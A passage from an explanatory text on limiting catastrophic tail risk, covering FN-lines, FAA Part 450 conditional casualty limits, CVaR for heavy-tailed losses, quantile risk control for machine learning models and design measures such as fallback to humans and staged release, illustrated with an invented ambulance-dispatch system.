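This is the Dutch industrial line, which assumes that the sites fail independently. If all 1,000 ran the same software and one fault made them all fail together, the standard deviation would be $1000n\sqrt{p}$ and the limit would be $0.000001/n^2$, a thousand times stricter. Anyone who applies the line to copies of one machine learning model should therefore recalculate $C$.

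The national rule can give odd results because a standard deviation also counts years that are better than average. A system that killed 10 people in half of all years and nobody in the others would score $5 + 3 \times 5 = 20$. It would appear worse than A, although it would never kill more people than A.

#### Criticism of the lines

HSE's guidance for inspectors reports that researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, so HSE prefers "potential loss of life", another name for expected deaths. A steep line is open to much the same objection as raising deaths to a power, because it makes each death count more when many others die too.

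However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes its policy that judgements about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. One way to do this is to make operators spend more for each death prevented. The guidance values preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentions a suggested ceiling of ten times the benefit. A backup system that prevented B's collapse would avert one expected death a year. The city would pay up to £1.65 million a year for it with no extra weight on large accidents, and up to £16.5 million a year at the ceiling. This seems better than a steep line because residents can see how much the extra caution costs.

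Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines in general are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, if the only possible accident at one plant would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of 0.0011, the plant fails the city's line with $a = 1$, which allows 0.001. Its expected harm is only 0.11 deaths a year. Another plant could have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with yearly probabilities of 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.0001. This plant just passes, although its expected harm is 0.28 deaths a year and its worst possible accident would kill ten times as many people.

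Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. That would rank these two plants sensibly, but someone would still have to choose how disutility rises with the number of deaths.

A line with $a = 1$ also needs a separate limit on average harm. If a system's exceedance curve ran exactly along the city's line, it would have a power-law tail with an index of 1, and every tenfold increase in the largest possible accident would add about 0.23 expected deaths a year, with no upper limit on the total. With $a = 2$, the total stays finite however large accidents can become, which is a better argument for the steeper slope than public aversion to large accidents.

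### Limiting the harm once a failure happens

All of these limits require the probability of a disaster, which is often the least certain number for a new system. The U.S. rules for rockets, known as Part 450, include a limit that doesn't use this probability. The FAA (2026) announced in March that Part 450 now covers all U.S. launch and reentry licensing.

A rocket that could devastate a town may meet the basic launch limit of 0.0001 expected casualties if its operator shows that it almost never fails. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a set of slides, observes that society is often less tolerant of one event with 10 casualties than of ten events with one casualty each. Part 450 therefore adds protection against severe accidents, based on conditional expected casualties:

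$$\mathbb{E}[\text{casualties} \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{\text{expected casualties from the failure}}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

The FAA's guidance for operators, *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), explains that dividing by the probability makes the result independent of how often the vehicle fails.

If a rocket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control during one second of flight near a town, and would cause an average of 0.5 casualties if it did, that second adds 0.00005 to expected casualties, half of what the basic limit allows. But the conditional figure, the average casualties if the rocket loses control, is 500 times the eCFR threshold of 0.001. Making the failure a hundred times rarer would reduce expected casualties but leave the conditional figure unchanged.

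An operator above the threshold can comply in two other ways. The first is flight abort, in which a safety system ends the flight before the rocket can endanger more people. The rule requires a more stringent safety system when a failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average. The second is to show that the vehicle is reliable enough. The FAA calculates that it would take 87,000 flights without a failure to show with 50% confidence that a vehicle matches the record of small aircraft, which have 8 fatal accidents per million flights. For 95% confidence, the 3/n rule gives about 375,000 flights. The FAA expects that, at first, only the phases of flight when an aircraft carries the rocket will qualify.

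The rocket threshold is based on aviation accident data. Of 12,644 fatal accidents involving small aircraft between 1982 and 2019, 117 killed someone on the ground, and the average was about 0.01 ground deaths per accident. The threshold is a tenth of that average, and it covers serious injuries as well as deaths.

Operators have to check each reasonably foreseeable type of failure separately, normally in one-second intervals, so they can't average a dangerous moment with safer ones. If a failure would cause 0.1 casualties during one second near a town and none during the next 99 seconds over the sea, the average over the 100 seconds would be 0.001, which is within the limit. But the figure for the first second is 100 times the limit, so the rocket fails the check. A failure doesn't need a minimum probability to count as reasonably foreseeable. The FAA wants a methodical assessment of the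 whole system and says that brainstorming is not enough.

The conditional figure is still an average, so a value of 0.001 could mean that one failure in 1,000 injures one person or that one in a million injures 1,000. The FAA recommends simulating at least 300 failures per interval, but a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million outcome. It asks for 75% confidence in the result and acknowledges that a few large samples sometimes determine that result.

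The city could write a similar rule that no foreseeable failure may kill more than 100 people on average once it happens. A has no such failure. B's collapse kills 1,000, so B fails even if its developer puts the probability at one in a billion. Because the rule doesn't depend on that probability, it is useful for machine learning systems, whose failure rates in unfamiliar conditions are mostly guesswork. But it also excludes systems whose disasters are extremely unlikely, such as many large dams, so it needs an exception for demonstrated reliability. The standard of evidence for that exception should be as demanding as the FAA's.

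### Tail limits when harm is heavy-tailed

B has one kind of disaster, of known size. Losses from the AI agent that manages customer accounts are harder to limit because they may follow a Pareto distribution with an uncertain tail index. The table uses an assumed minimum loss of €10,000.

| Tail index | 99% quantile | CVaR of the worst 1%, if no loss exceeds €1 billion | The same, if no loss exceeds €100 billion | The same, with no maximum |
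|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | €215,000 | €640,000 | €646,000 | €646,000 |
| 1.1 | €658,000 | €4.1 million | €5.2 million | €7.2 million |
| 0.8 | €3.2 million | €37 million | €113 million | Infinite |

CVaR can't be smaller than the mean, so it is infinite whenever the mean is. With a tail index of 0.8, both are infinite unless an analyst assumes a maximum loss, and a company that limits CVaR is then mostly limiting that assumed maximum. The quantile is finite at any tail index, but only because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are.

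Estimates of the tail also rely on very few events, since a record of 1,000 incidents has only ten in its worst 1%. B is even harder to judge from its record, because there is a 99% chance that ten years of records contain no collapse. The mean, the quantile and CVaR would then all be estimated at 9, and B would look better than A on all three. The city would need about 30,000 system-years, none with more than 100 deaths, to show from records alone that the yearly probability of exceeding 100 deaths is at most 0.0001.

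Developers who add a tail limit therefore still need to study how a system could fail, but they can use the limit to decide which failures to study. They may not be able to do this with a limit on the average.

### Methods for machine learning

Conformal risk control keeps a model's average loss within a limit. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) extends this kind of guarantee to the tail. The developer sorts the losses from a set of test examples and uses them to calculate, for every possible loss, a lower bound on the share of cases at or below it. The bounds all hold at once with a chosen confidence. They also limit every quantile. For example, if at least 99% of cases have a loss of 5 or less, the 99% quantile is at most 5. Limits on the quantiles in turn limit any weighted average of them, including the mean and CVaR. The developer can report all of these measures from the same test without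 weakening the guarantee.

The simplest version subtracts the same margin from every observed share. With $n$ examples and an error probability of $\delta$, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 95% confidence. Up to 3.9% of cases could therefore have the largest possible loss, so the bound on the CVaR of the worst 1% equals that loss. The developer would need about 15,000 examples to get a bound below that.

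*Quantile Risk Control* uses more refined statistics to get better bounds from limited data, but no such method can avoid the problem of unseen cases. By the 3/n rule, a test of 1,000 examples can't rule out that 0.3% of cases have the maximum loss. Without further assumptions, the 95% bound on the CVaR of the worst 1% therefore can't fall below about 0.3 times the maximum loss. If the maximum is a thousand deaths, the bound is at least about 300 deaths, even if the test found no harm.

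The method also accounts for developers who try several models. To compare 20 candidates, it divides the error probability by 20, which prevents a developer from testing candidates until one passes by luck. When no harm appears, this roughly doubles the number of examples needed, which is a reasonable tradeoff.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) reports that the original approach often overestimates the risk. It describes a later alternative that gives tighter bounds by estimating the distribution of losses directly and then adding a correction. It also points out that extreme caution often makes a model's output less informative, so the lowest possible risk isn't the goal. The program that flags every scan is an example of such caution.

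*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo et al., 2023) applies such bounds to language models. A developer tests several candidate prompts, the instructions given to the model before a user's question, and keeps those whose upper bound on the chosen measure is within the limit. The measure can be CVaR, which distinguishes between two prompts with the same average harm when one occasionally produces a very harmful reply.

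#### Controlling the tail during training

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer can limit CVaR instead of expected harm. Suppose a delivery robot can use a quiet street, where it has a 10% chance each year of causing 20 lost days, or a main road, where it has a 0.5% chance of causing 400. Both routes cause an average of 2 lost days a year. The CVaR, taken over the worst 5% of years, is 20 lost days for the street and 40 for the main road, so a limit of 30 keeps the robot off the main road.

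The robot has to learn this from rare events. A batch of 100 simulated years on the main road has a 61% chance of not including the accident, in which case the robot learns to treat the road as harmless. Larger batches and importance sampling help, but both require a simulator that can produce the accident.

Distributionally robust training prepares a model for a range of probability distributions instead of only the one in its data. Minimizing CVaR is a special case. The CVaR of the worst 1% equals the highest expected harm under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as before. For B, the worst such distribution raises the chance of a collapse from 0.001 to 0.1, and the expected harm becomes $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1009 = 109$. A CVaR limit therefore also protects against underestimating the probability of a known disaster. If the disaster is missing from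 the data, its estimated probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 100, so the limit offers no such protection.

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a related method as a kind of safety reserve. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown conditions, $R(h,\theta)$ for the risk of model $h$ under them, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the risk of the best possible model if someone knew $\theta$. Training then tries to keep

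$$\max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

small. Suppose the best possible models would cause 4 deaths in ordinary conditions and 10 in a heatwave. One available model causes 5 and 20, and another causes 8 and 12. The first can be up to 10 deaths worse than the best, and the second at most 4, so this method selects the second. If the heatwave never comes, the choice costs three lives. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a heatwave, but someone has to think of including it.

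### Measures that need no probabilities

Engineers made systems safer long before they could calculate tail probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick write risk as the hazard divided by the safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk small, but only removing the hazard can make it zero. The city can take either approach without knowing how likely B's collapse is. The figures below are invented to show how each approach might change the tail.

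| Change to B | Deaths in a normal year | Chance of collapse | Extra deaths in a collapse | Expected deaths | CVaR of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 109 |
| Each station dispatches its own ambulances | 9.5 | 0 | None | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Capacity for twice the most calls expected | 9 | 0.0002 | 1,000 | 9.2 | 29 |
| Human dispatchers take over | 9 | 0.001 | 50 | 9.05 | 14 |
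| B serves a tenth of the city and A the rest | 9.9 | 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 20 |

#### Removing the hazard

If B collapses because every ambulance depends on one central computer, the city can let each station dispatch its own. This rules out that collapse, but the stations coordinate less well, and an average of half a life more is lost in a normal year. Similarly, an AI agent that can open only one customer's records at a time can't expose all of them in one mistake, but it will work more slowly.

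Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest using models that people can interpret and excluding inputs that don't cause the outcome. Engineers can then find and remove patterns that hold only by accident in the training data. These choices may lower accuracy on standard tests. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't count explanations added to a complex model afterwards as inherently safe design, because such an explanation isn't the rule the model uses.

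#### Safety margins

Designing B to handle twice the greatest number of calls anyone expects makes a collapse rarer but no less deadly. The drawback is that the extra equipment sits idle almost all the time.

A margin can also protect against mistakes in the assumptions behind a limit. If the authority required a sensitivity of 97% from the scan reader instead of 94.25%, the model would stay within its limit even if 3.8% of missed cancers were fatal instead of the assumed 2%. The developer would have to pay for more data or accept more false alarms. But a margin helps little when an assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, which can happen with new systems.

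#### Failing safely

Human dispatchers could take over when B collapses. Collapses would be just as frequent but far less deadly. The city would have to employ dispatchers who rarely have anything to do, and keep them in practice for a collapse.

A model can fail safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Developers often have the model do this when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means little where there were few or no training examples, because the boundary's position there is largely an assumption. They recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person. This works for scans, but a system that has to act within milliseconds can't wait for a person, so it can only stop in some reasonable way.

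Stopping can be dangerous too. A car that halts on a motorway may cause a crash, and debris from a destroyed rocket could fall on people. The launch rule therefore requires operators to set their abort limits to avoid aborts that would put the public at greater risk than continuing the flight.

#### Caps on scale and staged release

If B serves only a tenth of the city, a collapse kills about 100 people instead of 1,000. Expected deaths stay at 10 because the other residents keep system A, so 0.9 more people die in a normal year than if B served the whole city. The cap works only if the rest of the city uses a different system, because ten separate copies of B, each serving a tenth of the residents, could still collapse together if they shared a fault.

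Staged release is a cap that the city raises as it gains experience. The city might start B with 1% of residents, where a collapse would kill about 10 people, and then expand it to 10% and later to everyone. The other residents go without the benefits of B while they wait, but common faults appear while they can do little damage.

A trial probably won't reveal rare faults. A one-year trial of B has a 99.9% chance of going smoothly, so a successful trial is almost no evidence about the disaster that worried the city. A fault that occurs only when thousands of people call at once can't appear while B handles 1% of the calls. Before the last stage, the city should run B on simulated calls at full emergency load and have the human dispatchers practise taking over.
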